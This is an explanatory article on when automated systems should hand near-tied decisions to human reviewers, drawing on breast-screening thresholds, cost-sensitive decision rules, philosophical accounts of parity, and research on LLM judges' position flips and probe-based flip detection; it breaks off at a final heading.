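# Human review of AI decisions between near-equal options

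## What a close call is and where automated systems meet one

In human review of close calls, an automated system hands a case to a person when it cannot clearly favour one of the leading options, and decides the rest itself. How well this works depends first on what "close" means, and the obvious meaning is wrong for many decisions.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a simulation from Malmö, Sweden, in which software working alone labelled a scan abnormal if it scored 7.57 or more out of 10. The evidence about a woman at 7.56 and a woman at 7.57 is practically the same, yet in a real programme run this way, the woman at 7.57 would be called back to the clinic and the other would get a letter saying that all is well.

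The Malmö researchers also simulated a different arrangement with the same software. Scans that scored 3 or less counted as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read the scans that scored between 3 and 9.99. Under this arrangement, the woman at 7.56 gets two human readers for the same scan and score, because the designers chose a different rule for scores in that range.

Somebody has to design that second arrangement. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that machine-learning models return a prediction for every input, however poor the evidence. It surveys models with a "reject option", in which a second component estimates whether the prediction is likely to be wrong and, if so, the model outputs a rejection symbol instead of an answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions,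 warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can detect high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case to a person. Its example of a case that should be handed over is a benefits claim in which the income records conflict with the income the claimant declared.

### The terms

A *score* is the number a system attaches to an option or a case, like the 7.56 above. A *threshold* is the score at which the outcome switches from one option to another. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) notes that mammography software commonly scores scans from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and that the score cannot guide a recall or a biopsy until somebody chooses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for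 tests.

The *margin* is the difference between the system's scores for its best and second-best options. If a system gives 51% to one diagnosis and 49% to another, the margin is two percentage points.

*Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being right. Many scores are not probabilities but are easily mistaken for them. For example, a scale might sort scans into ten equal groups by risk, with 10 the highest. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical rate of cancer in European programmes that screen every two years at 0.5% of scans. At that rate, only one in twenty women with an alarming-looking score of 10 would have cancer, even if every cancer fell into that group.

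*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives the standard example: when a calibrated system assigns cases a 95% probability of belonging to a class, about 95% of them do.

*Deferral* means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. The *deferral band* is the range of scores for which this happens, and the *reviewer* is the person who decides or checks a deferred case. Deferral requires more than abstention, in which a model only declines to answer, for example by outputting a rejection symbol. Someone must also arrange for a person with the time and authority to take the case.

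A *close call* is a case in which the system's evidence or values do not clearly favour one of the leading options. This definition does not cover every difficult case. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a model cannot recover the right answer in some region of the data (for example, because the classes overlap there), from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A novel case may well deserve human review, but it need not be a close call, because the system may still give one option a high score and a wide margin over the others.

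### A 50% probability is not the same as a close decision

A close call is a decision in which the available actions are nearly tied. Many people picture it as a 50% chance of disease and a 50% chance of health, but that describes how uncertain the system is about the facts. The system has to choose an action, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the usual rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that option doesn't match the most probable state of affairs.

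Suppose the programme counts a missed disease as 20 units of harm, a needless recall as 1, and a correct decision as 0. Take 21 women whose scans each carry a 1-in-21 probability of disease. On average, one of them is ill. If the programme recalls all 21, it makes 20 needless recalls, for a total of 20 units of harm. If it recalls nobody, it misses one disease, which is also 20 units, so the two actions are tied.

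If the system gives each of 100 women a 50% chance of being ill, recalling all of them does 50 units of harm and recalling none does 1,000. The decision is easy even though the system is as uncertain as it can be about who is ill.

Let *p* be the probability of disease. Recalling a woman has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and not recalling her has an expected cost of *p* × 20. These are equal when 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/21, or about 4.8%. The general formula, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes from Elkan's work, divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. The result is 50% only when the two errors cost the same.

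| Probability of disease | Expected cost of recall | Expected cost of no recall | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 | No recall, by 0.79 |
| 4.8% (1/21) | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 | Recall, by 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 10.00 | Recall, by 9.50 |

At the tie, the system assigns a probability of about 95% to "no disease", which is about 90 percentage points more than it assigns to the other diagnosis. A search for low confidence or a thin margin between diagnoses would miss this close call and find the 50% cases instead. To find it, the search would have to compare the expected costs of the two actions.

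Standard software does not make this correction by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, states that a two-class classifier cuts at a probability of 50% by default and that this is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. With costs of 20 and 1, that default would label a scan with a 10% probability of disease as healthy, although recalling the woman has less than half the expected cost. However, Muric and Minton show that the cases nearest 50% are the ones to review if the aim is only to get as many cases right as possible and the probabilities are calibrated.

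The same arithmetic can be used to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on a method for judging diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Real medical thresholds are often much lower. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, bases its recommendations for suspected cancer referrals on a 3% risk. If referring and not referring are equally good at 3%, one missed cancer is as bad as about 32 unnecessary referrals. The NICE committee chose 3% by consensus, so this ratio is implied by its choice and is not an estimate it published. In breast imaging, the threshold between an early follow-up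 scan and a biopsy is 2%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

A case can be close for one organisation and easy for another with the same evidence. At a 5% probability of disease, a programme that considers a missed disease as bad as 20 needless recalls faces nearly a tie, while one that considers it as bad as four should clearly not recall. An organisation may also be unsure how to weigh the two errors. If its officials would defend any ratio between 10 and 40, the tie falls somewhere between 2.4% and 9.1%. Better software won't narrow that range, because the doubt is about values. There may even be no exact ratio to find, if the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

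A cost threshold needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, because uncalibrated scores only let a user rank cases. If the disease turns up in 10% of the scans that a system marks as 5%, those scans look like close calls but are not. Even a correct threshold does not defer any cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) observes that traditional cost-sensitive methods still force every case into a single class. A scan at 4.7% and a scan at 4.9% get opposite answers, just as the scans at 7.56 and 7.57 did.

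### Four settings

The breast scan is an example of the first setting, classification near a threshold. Each case has its own score, but the threshold stays fixed once someone sets it. The right threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. Later events often show which decision was right.

When an employer uses software to rank two hundred applicants for ten interview places, the close call is between the tenth and the eleventh, only one of whom can have the last place. Neither applicant's score alone shows that the call is close, because the cut-off depends on how strong the other applicants are. A face search also returns a ranked list, but there the close call may be at the top, where two faces score almost alike and an investigator wants one name.

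In pairwise judging, a system picks the better of two items without applying a threshold. Developers use language models this way to grade the answers of other language models. Often no later fact shows which answer was better, so confidence, the probability of being right, is hard to interpret.

The fourth setting is an agent choosing between approaches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. It lists offering the user a choice between proposed approaches as one reason Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stops work. The agent drafts these options itself rather than scoring a fixed list, so a user who picks between two of them may never learn of a third that the agent did not produce. The decision also comes in the middle of a task,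 so asking the user holds up the work.

### Approving, selecting and monitoring

People can be involved in automated decisions in several ways, and the usual terms do not separate them well. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in the loop" for people who give a system real-time feedback and "human on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead distinguish the two by the person's causal role, a difference that can look small on a screen. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution, as when a system acts only after a human approves. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default but the person can stop it or change the result, as when a system gives a human thirty seconds to object.

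In its purest form, a gate requires a person to approve every decision. Claude Code works this way by default, asking the user to approve each action. But people may not give every decision their full attention. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass as a matter of routine is no oversight at all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it, makes routine approval more likely.

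Aggregate monitoring lies at the other end, with people looking at logs, error rates and samples after the system has acted. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Baum and Laux stress that this kind of review corrects the system's future behaviour but leaves past decisions unchanged. An audit in April may lead to a better threshold in May, but it does not by itself help the woman who got the wrong letter in March. Timing matters more than frequency here. If a clinic holds back a week's letters until someone has checked the batch, the checker can still change each of them.

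Reviewing selected cases, the main subject from here on, lies between the two. The system decides most cases alone and defers the others to people. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Danish simulation of this design, in which software cleared scans that scored below 5, recalled women whose scans scored above 9.989, and left the rest to two radiologists. That band covers half the scale, so it includes a great many scans that are not close calls. In a Swedish trial in the same review, at least one radiologist read each scan and two read those the software scored as riskiest, so the software allocated human effort without deciding any case alone.

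Selective review does not fit neatly on either side of Baum and Laux's line. When the system defers a scan, the reviewer is a gate, because no decision is issued until the reviewer acts. The other scans have no gate, and usually nobody is monitoring the system as it decides them. Whoever sets the limits of the deferral band therefore has a good deal of power over the outcome without seeing a scan. Baum and Laux would count that person as on the loop too, in what they call the anticipatory mode, as long as the limits can be revised in response to how the system behaves. Selective review depends on the system's ability to pick out the hard cases, unlike a gate on every decision or a random sample of logs. If the system puts a hard case outside the band, it decides that case automatically, and no reviewer sees it before the decision takes effect.

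## Equal, uncertain or on a par: three ways two options can be close

A deferral band selects cases by score, but two options can score nearly the same for different reasons. Suppose recruitment software gives two candidates 81 points each when one interview place remains. The candidates may be equally good for the job. One may be better, although the software cannot determine which. Or they may be on a par in Chang's sense, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The recruiter cannot tell from the scores which of these is true.

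Equality is the simplest case, because nobody loses anything by taking either option. Villiger notes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) that a rational agent can pick at random among options that share the highest expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Uncertainty about which option is better can come from ignorance or from chance. A clinic that does not know whether a lump is a cyst or a tumour is ignorant of a fact that already exists, and a biopsy would probably reveal it. Once the clinic knows the exact type of tumour, it may still not know which of two treatments would give the patient the longer life, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. More information cannot help, so the clinic can only compare the treatments' expected values. If those are the same, the treatments are equal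 for the purpose of choosing, even though one would have turned out better. A new genetic test may show that what looked like chance was ignorance.

Parity is harder to define. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) contrasts the question of whether a treatment will improve a patient's condition, which has a right answer even if nobody knows it, with the question of how best to allocate limited medical resources in a pandemic, which may not have one. Officials could know exactly who would live and die under each policy and still be torn between saving the most lives and treating the sickest first.

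### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a thought experiment to find out whether two options are equal. Joseph Raz proposed a version of it in 1986, and Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), sets it out premise by premise:

1. Start with two options, A and B, neither of which is better than the other.
2. Improve A slightly to get A+, which is clearly better than A.
3. Compare A+ with B. If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B, because whatever beats one of two equal options also beats the other.
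4. If A+ is not better than B, then A and B were not equal.

Two identical kettles at the same price are equal options, so if the shop takes £1 off one of them, any buyer who cares about money should now want that one.

A selection panel is torn between two job candidates. A is an excellent programmer who has hardly managed anyone, and B is an excellent manager who programs adequately. A then completes a short course in a programming language that the team uses, and so becomes a better candidate, A+. The panel will probably still be torn between A+ and B. If the panel is right not to prefer A+, then the original candidates were not equal.

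Chang adds some safeguards. The comparison needs a fixed standard, such as "goodness for this job", and the improvement has to count by that standard. If the improvement is so slight that the panel could have misjudged it, the panel should imagine a bigger one. But Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that a big enough improvement will settle the matter. If A also had ten years of successful management experience, A would get the interview.

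The recruitment software cannot reproduce the panel's judgment with a single score. If the course is worth half a point, A+ scores 81.5 and B scores 81, so the software ranks A+ above B.

The test does not show that the candidates are on a par, because uncertainty can produce the same result. Suppose someone has tossed a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets £100. Adding £1 to the left-hand box does not reveal which box holds more money. But one box was better from the start, so the first step of the test was false. The choice is also easy, because the left-hand box is now worth £51 on average and the right-hand one £50. If a tie in expected value were the panel's only problem, a small improvement would break it in the same way. A panel that is still torn afterwards either lacks definite probabilities or has a difficulty that probabilities do not capture.

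### Five explanations

Philosophers disagree about why the test gives the result it does for the candidates. In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection of papers on the dispute, Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurability" as a neutral label for every case in which neither option is determinately better and the two are not determinately equal.

**Hidden ignorance.** The simplest explanation is that one candidate is better, or that they are exactly equal, and the panel cannot tell. Andersson and Herlitz cite Donald Regan (1997) for this view, which is called epistemic because it attributes the difficulty to limits in what people know. Comparing people on many qualities at once is hard and judges make mistakes, so the view can explain their hesitation without a new relation between values.

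Chang objects with an example in which a diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. The only question is how the desserts taste to the diner now, and the diner is the authority on that, so no fact seems to be missing. The objection is strong for desserts but weaker for job candidates, because a panel has no such authority over who will do the job well, and there is nearly always more to learn. Chang answers that since some choices are hard even when no information is missing, nobody should assume that missing information is what makes the others hard. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how many hiring decisions are hard because of missing information and how many are hard without it.

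**Incomparability.** Raz concluded that options like these cannot be compared at all. Anyone who thinks that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways two things can compare, as they are for length or weight, will naturally conclude this when none of the three holds.

Very different things are often still comparable. Chang's example, which Laitinen and Sahlgren retell, involves Michelangelo, Mozart and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so a sculptor can be compared with a composer. Chang then imagines improving Talentlessi in small steps until he is as good as Mozart. She holds that no single small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too.

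Chang also objects that people could not choose rationally between incomparable options, yet they seem to choose rationally between careers all the time. Andersson and Herlitz describe a possible answer, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, that counts a choice as rational if the chosen option is not worse than any alternative. By that standard, the panel may interview either candidate.

**Parity.** If the candidates are comparable and none of the three usual relations holds, there must be a fourth, as Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity*. Her later paper defines this relation by whether a difference in value favours one option and whether its size is greater than zero. When one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and favours that option. When two options are equal, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference is greater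 than zero but still favours neither. Two student essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but derivative. The difference between them is real, but a marker may have no reason to put either first.

Parity also differs from equality in a chain of comparisons. A+ can be on a par with B, and B on a par with A, even though A+ is better than A.

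The most damaging objection concerns the series of small steps from Talentlessi to Mozart. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the series works like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, small steps can lead from a comparable pair to an incomparable one without any particular step making the pair incomparable.

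John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and the ones in between are borderline. "Redder" could be made precise in several ways, called sharpenings, and a borderline colour is redder than the orange on only some of them. Broome says the same of "better". A+ is better than A on every sharpening but better than B on only some, so the result of the small-improvement test can be explained without a fourth relation.

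Broome once supported this view with the collapsing principle. Roughly, if Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* offers a counterexample, and Broome's chapter retells one of Elson's about a traveller who wants only to visit a large country. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Applied to France and China, it implies that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal rule. Elson still thinks hard cases are vague cases, and defends that view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

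Broome now relies more on a puzzle about sequences of choices. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or escape to Britain to fight. On Monday he turns down a fairly safe escape and stays. On Tuesday only a dangerous escape is available, and he takes it. This is definitely worse than the escape he turned down on Monday. If staying is on a par with both escapes, neither choice was wrong. On Broome's view, every sharpening makes one of the two choices a mistake, although there may be no fact about which one. An AI agent that settles each close call separately could similarly reject a good software design in favour of a very different one, then swap that for an inferior version of the first.

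Chang replies in the same collection that people who change direction in life often bear such a loss, and that they need not be irrational. Her main objection is that if it is vague whether a man is bald, a speaker can settle the question by stipulating that he is, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open which is better. The objection has force for hiring too. A company can decree that a "good candidate" means a good programmer first and a good manager second, but its staff can still sensibly ask whether that was the right decision.

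Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, allow that there may be more than one reasonable way to weigh the things that matter, each giving a complete, permissible ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking, and two options are equal if they tie in every one. If the rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable.

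Suppose the panel marks candidates out of 10 for technical skill and for management. A gets 9 and 5, A+ gets 10 and 5, and B gets 5 and 9. The panel thinks three weights for technical skill are reasonable, with the rest going to management.

| Weight on technical skill | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight, so it is better than A. But it scores higher than B at only two of the three weights, so it is not better than B. Ordinary arithmetic therefore produces the pattern in the small-improvement test.

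The model also allows degrees. A+ ranks above B in two-thirds of the permissible rankings. If it did so in nearly all of them, Hájek and Rabinowicz would call A+ "almost better". They illustrate this by comparing Einstein's genius with that of several composers. Einstein and Bach are hard to rank. The comparison is easier with Chopin and easier still with Schumann, and Einstein was simply a greater genius than Salieri.

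The screening officials who would defend any cost ratio between 10 and 40 may be in the same position as the panel. At a 5% probability of disease, a ratio of 10 favours no recall and a ratio of 40 favours recall. The two ratios would still favour different options if the recall appointment were slightly less unpleasant.

Broome objects that this approach does not properly explain the student's mistake. Rabinowicz forbids preferences that go round in a circle, and the student seems to prefer staying to the safe escape, the safe escape to the dangerous one, and the dangerous one to staying. But if the student changes his mind overnight, he never holds all three preferences at once, so he breaks no rule. A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to decide which rankings are permissible. If the panel had allowed only weights of 50% and above, A+ would have been better than B.

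These last two accounts use almost the same test, which calls one option better than another only if every complete ranking in a set places it higher. Broome treats the rankings as ways of making a word precise, while Hájek and Rabinowicz treat them as preferences that a person may reasonably have. The accounts can also be combined, as Rabinowicz (2009) shows in *Incommensurability and vagueness* by adding vagueness to a model that already allows several kinds of incommensurability.

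### Does parity set a hard limit on machines?

Goodman accepts Chang's theory and argues that it sets a limit on AI that no technical progress can remove. Goodman starts from the utility model of rational choice, which gives every option a number. The model assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options an agent prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent between them. When two options are on a par, none of these three is true.

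Goodman then argues that machine learning depends on the same assumption. Developers train a model with an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the researcher Richard Sutton has proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some such reward. Goodman concludes that if some options are on a par, Sutton's hypothesis is false and AI cannot resolve hard choices. It would then also be a mistake to try to align AI with human values by inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour, because people do not have one.

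Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Suppose 50 of 100 female applicants and 30 of 100 male applicants are qualified, the software identifies them all correctly, and there are 40 places. One definition of fairness requires that qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of a place, which gives 25 places to women and 15 to men. Another requires that all female and male applicants have the same chance, qualified or not, which gives 20 places to each group, so the software cannot satisfy both. Goodman holds that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people, as moral agents, can commit to one.

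This argument fails because a machine does not need a complete utility function over the options it compares. An objective function used in training measures how well the model is doing, which need not be the same as how good the options are. Developers could train a model on pairs of candidates that experts had labelled "first better", "second better", "equal" or "on a par". The objective function would give a single number for the model's accuracy, but the model would output one of the four labels for each pair. Laitinen and Sahlgren think that this kind of training would need new and hugely complex datasets, since parity is a fact about a pair and cannot be worked out from a separate score for each candidate. That is a serious practical obstacle, but it does not show that such training is impossible.

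A machine can also leave a ranking incomplete without learning parity from examples. A short program could calculate the totals in the table above and pick a winner only when the same option has the higher total under all three weights. It would rank A+ above A and leave A+ and B unranked. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter that cites Goodman's argument, Chang says that some of the most sophisticated technology already allows for incompleteness, but she considers parity a distinct phenomenon that needs a new approach to design. She would also reject giving each candidate a range of scores, such as 78 to 84, and treating overlapping ranges as parity. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she offers a mathematical proof that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

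Some working software already ranks options only partially. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. The policies differed in total deaths, regional inequality and how far organs had to travel. The researchers eliminated every policy that did worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, then left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

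However, this technique, called Pareto optimisation, does not identify hard choices. It keeps any option that does best on at least one goal, so it would put preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake on the same list. It also cannot distinguish equal options from incommensurable ones. The more common technique combines all the goals into one weighted total, which rules out incommensurability from the start. Wang therefore agrees with Goodman that current AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, but thinks that an ensemble of models might solve this. Wang also criticises Goodman for not saying which kind of AI the argument is about and for not discussing advanced language models, which can at least produce text stating that a choice is hard.

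Goodman's argument holds up only as a claim that people have to supply the values. The program can report that the panel's three weights give different results, but nothing in the candidates' files shows that those are the right three weights or that the panel should settle on 50%. The fairness example also proves less than Goodman suggests. The conflict between the two definitions of fairness shows that an employer has to give something up, but one side of the trade-off could still be clearly better. To show that the definitions are on a par, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement test, applied to a particular employer and job.

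### What a reviewer can add

If two options are equal, having a person review the choice delays it without improving it. A committee asked to choose between two identical kettles, for example, can't pick a better one. The same holds when the outcome depends on chance and the two options have the same expected value.

If one option is better but the system cannot determine which, the reviewer needs more information, such as a biopsy result, a reference from a candidate's former employer or a document the system never had. A reviewer with only the system's file can still help by reading it better, but spending longer on it will not supply missing facts.

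If the options are on a par, more facts of that kind will not settle the choice, and the reviewer has to make a judgment of value. Accounts of parity differ on what that involves. On Broome's view, the reviewer can make "good for this job" more precise. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's view, the reviewer can decide by adopting one of the permissible weightings. On Chang's view, the reviewer can commit to one of the things at stake, and a coin flip is not a substitute for doing so. A defender of the epistemic view would say that one candidate was better all along and tell the reviewer to get more information.

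Close calls often mix these conditions. A panel may be unsure how well A would cope with managing people and also unsure how much management matters. It can first ask whether any fact would settle the choice, and look for that fact if it is worth the trouble. If the panel is still torn, it can ask whether a slight improvement in one candidate would settle it. If so, the candidates are close to equal and either will do. If not, whoever is responsible for the team has to decide whether it needs a programmer or a manager more. A contractor hired to check applications can telephone a referee but should not make that decision.

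## Whether a system can recognise its own close calls

A panel can look for a missing fact, or decide what its team needs most, only if the software passes the choice to it. To do that, the software needs a measurable sign that the choice is close. The five main candidates, each of which misses some close calls, are the margin, the entropy of the system's probabilities, its stated confidence, disagreement between retrained copies of the model, and a change of verdict when the options swap places.

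### Margin, entropy and stated confidence

Many classifiers give every option a probability. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) lists three common signals calculated from these probabilities. The highest probability shows how confident the system is in its leading answer, the margin compares the top two answers, and entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread across the answers. Entropy is calculated by multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely answers.

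With only two options, the three measures rank cases in the same order. With more options they can disagree, as they do for these two patients:

| Probabilities of the possible diagnoses | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 48%, 2% | 50% | 2 points | 1.12 bits |
| 50%, then five at 10% each | 50% | 40 points | 2.16 bits |

Only the margin identifies the first patient as the close call. The highest probability is the same for both patients, and entropy is higher for the second, whose leading diagnosis is far more likely than any other. None of the three measures includes costs, so all of them would miss the scan with a 4.8% probability of disease, where recall and no recall are tied.

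A system can recognise its own close calls only if its probabilities carry information about its errors. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that make decisions in a game and pass their least confident ones to a slower reasoning model. It scored each model's confidence by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One trained model had an AUROC of 0.87 and did better when it passed on its least confident decisions, although its own answers were no better than those of its untrained version. For the two models that were most accurate without training, deferring by confidence worked no better than deferring at random, so a system can evidently be good at a task without being good at spotting its own mistakes.

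*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that all the uncertainty-based methods it tested on medical images were overconfident, so small changes in the deferral threshold sometimes made the share of deferred images jump to 100%.

A user can also ask a language model to state its confidence or score each option. The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. It is also likely to be a round number. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three language models scored 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 74.7% and 99.6% of their scores, depending on the model, were multiples of five. With scores like these, a three-point margin is rare, and many answers that differ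 slightly will get the same score.

Coarser scoring formats produce more ties. When the models could only accept or reject each answer, at least two answers shared the top score for 77–78% of prompts, compared with 40–47% on the 100-point scale. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often answers tied, and the choice of model for less than 1%. A scale with two values has to produce many ties, but these results mean that a designer can greatly change the number of apparent close calls just by changing the scale.

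A model can also give two answers nearly equal scores yet consistently choose the same one when comparing them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of strong answers, repeating every comparison 50 times. When the models scored each answer separately, the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When they compared the answers, they usually picked the same winner. On the median question, 4–6% of runs departed from the most common verdict. The average was 13.6%, because the verdicts on some questions were very unstable.

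Repeating a comparison therefore reveals some close calls, but not the ones where a judge has a steady preference for something irrelevant. Length is a likely example, since a judge that always prefers the longer of two equally good answers will give the same verdict every time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested language-model judges in several languages. When people rated two answers as a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases.

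### Disagreement between equally accurate models

If developers train a model twice on the same data, starting from different random settings, the two versions can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it on eight datasets by comparing models that performed within 1% of a baseline model. Depending on the dataset, the choice of model changed the prediction for between 4% and 53% of people. In one dataset on violent reoffending, it changed the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

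A wide margin between a model's estimate and the decision threshold doesn't rule out a close call. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 50%. Its model might put an applicant at 30% while another model with the same overall accuracy puts the same applicant at 55%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures this disagreement with a "viable prediction range", which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-optimal model gives a person. If the range includes the threshold, the case is close even if the deployed model's margin is wide.

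Banerjee and colleagues turn this into a rule for human review. They train several models and score each case by combining the margin of the models' joint prediction with how much each model's prediction varies when its input changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to an expert. In their experiments with language models that classified text and tables, this left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than auditing a single model did, but sent moderately more cases to experts. Their analysis assumes that the expert labels every such case correctly.

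Training several models takes more computing than training one, and models can agree and still be wrong, as Banerjee and colleagues stress. If recruiters used to underrate applicants from a certain university, every model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same, because retraining changes the random factors in training but doesn't correct errors in the data.

### Swapping the order

After a language model compares two answers, a tester can show it the same answers in the opposite order. If the model then picks a different answer, this is called a position flip. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this test on four small open models with 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better. Between 31% and 50% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

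Repeating the comparison would not have revealed this. When the researchers reran 100 of the pairs in the original order, with the models set to always pick their most probable output, no verdict changed. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts.

The models' original verdicts were right 47–51% of the time on the pairs that flipped, compared with 60–69% on the other pairs. When the winner changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy over both orders must be 50%, which partly explains the first range. The second range means that 31–40% of the stable verdicts were wrong, so a judge that passes the swap test may still have picked the worse answer. Because the benchmark names a better answer in every pair, a flip here shows that the judge could not reliably tell which answer was better, not that the two were equally good.

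The swap test doubles the number of comparisons, so Shaik and colleagues looked for a way to predict a flip from the first comparison alone. As a language model produces text, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model gave its verdict. They trained a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the verdict will flip. They used the second comparison only during training, to label which verdicts had flipped.

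The probe was compared with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the margin between its internal scores for the two verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and the verdict itself. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a randomly chosen pair whose verdict flips gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen pair whose verdict does not.

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | AUROC of internal margin alone | AUROC of combined baseline | AUROC of probe |
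|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

For the Llama model, the ordinary signals barely predicted flips. The probe did better for every judge, so the models' internal states contain information about flips that is missing from their stated confidence and margins. Without retraining, the same probes reached 0.69–0.85 on 1,802 comparisons from another benchmark. However, Shaik and colleagues asked for a confidence score before the verdict, which may have made that score less useful. They also did not test how many comparisons the probe would save in practice, and the probe needs access to the residual stream, which users of closed commercial models do not have. An AUROC of 0.62 is too low to replace the second comparison.

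### Do flips mean that the options are close?

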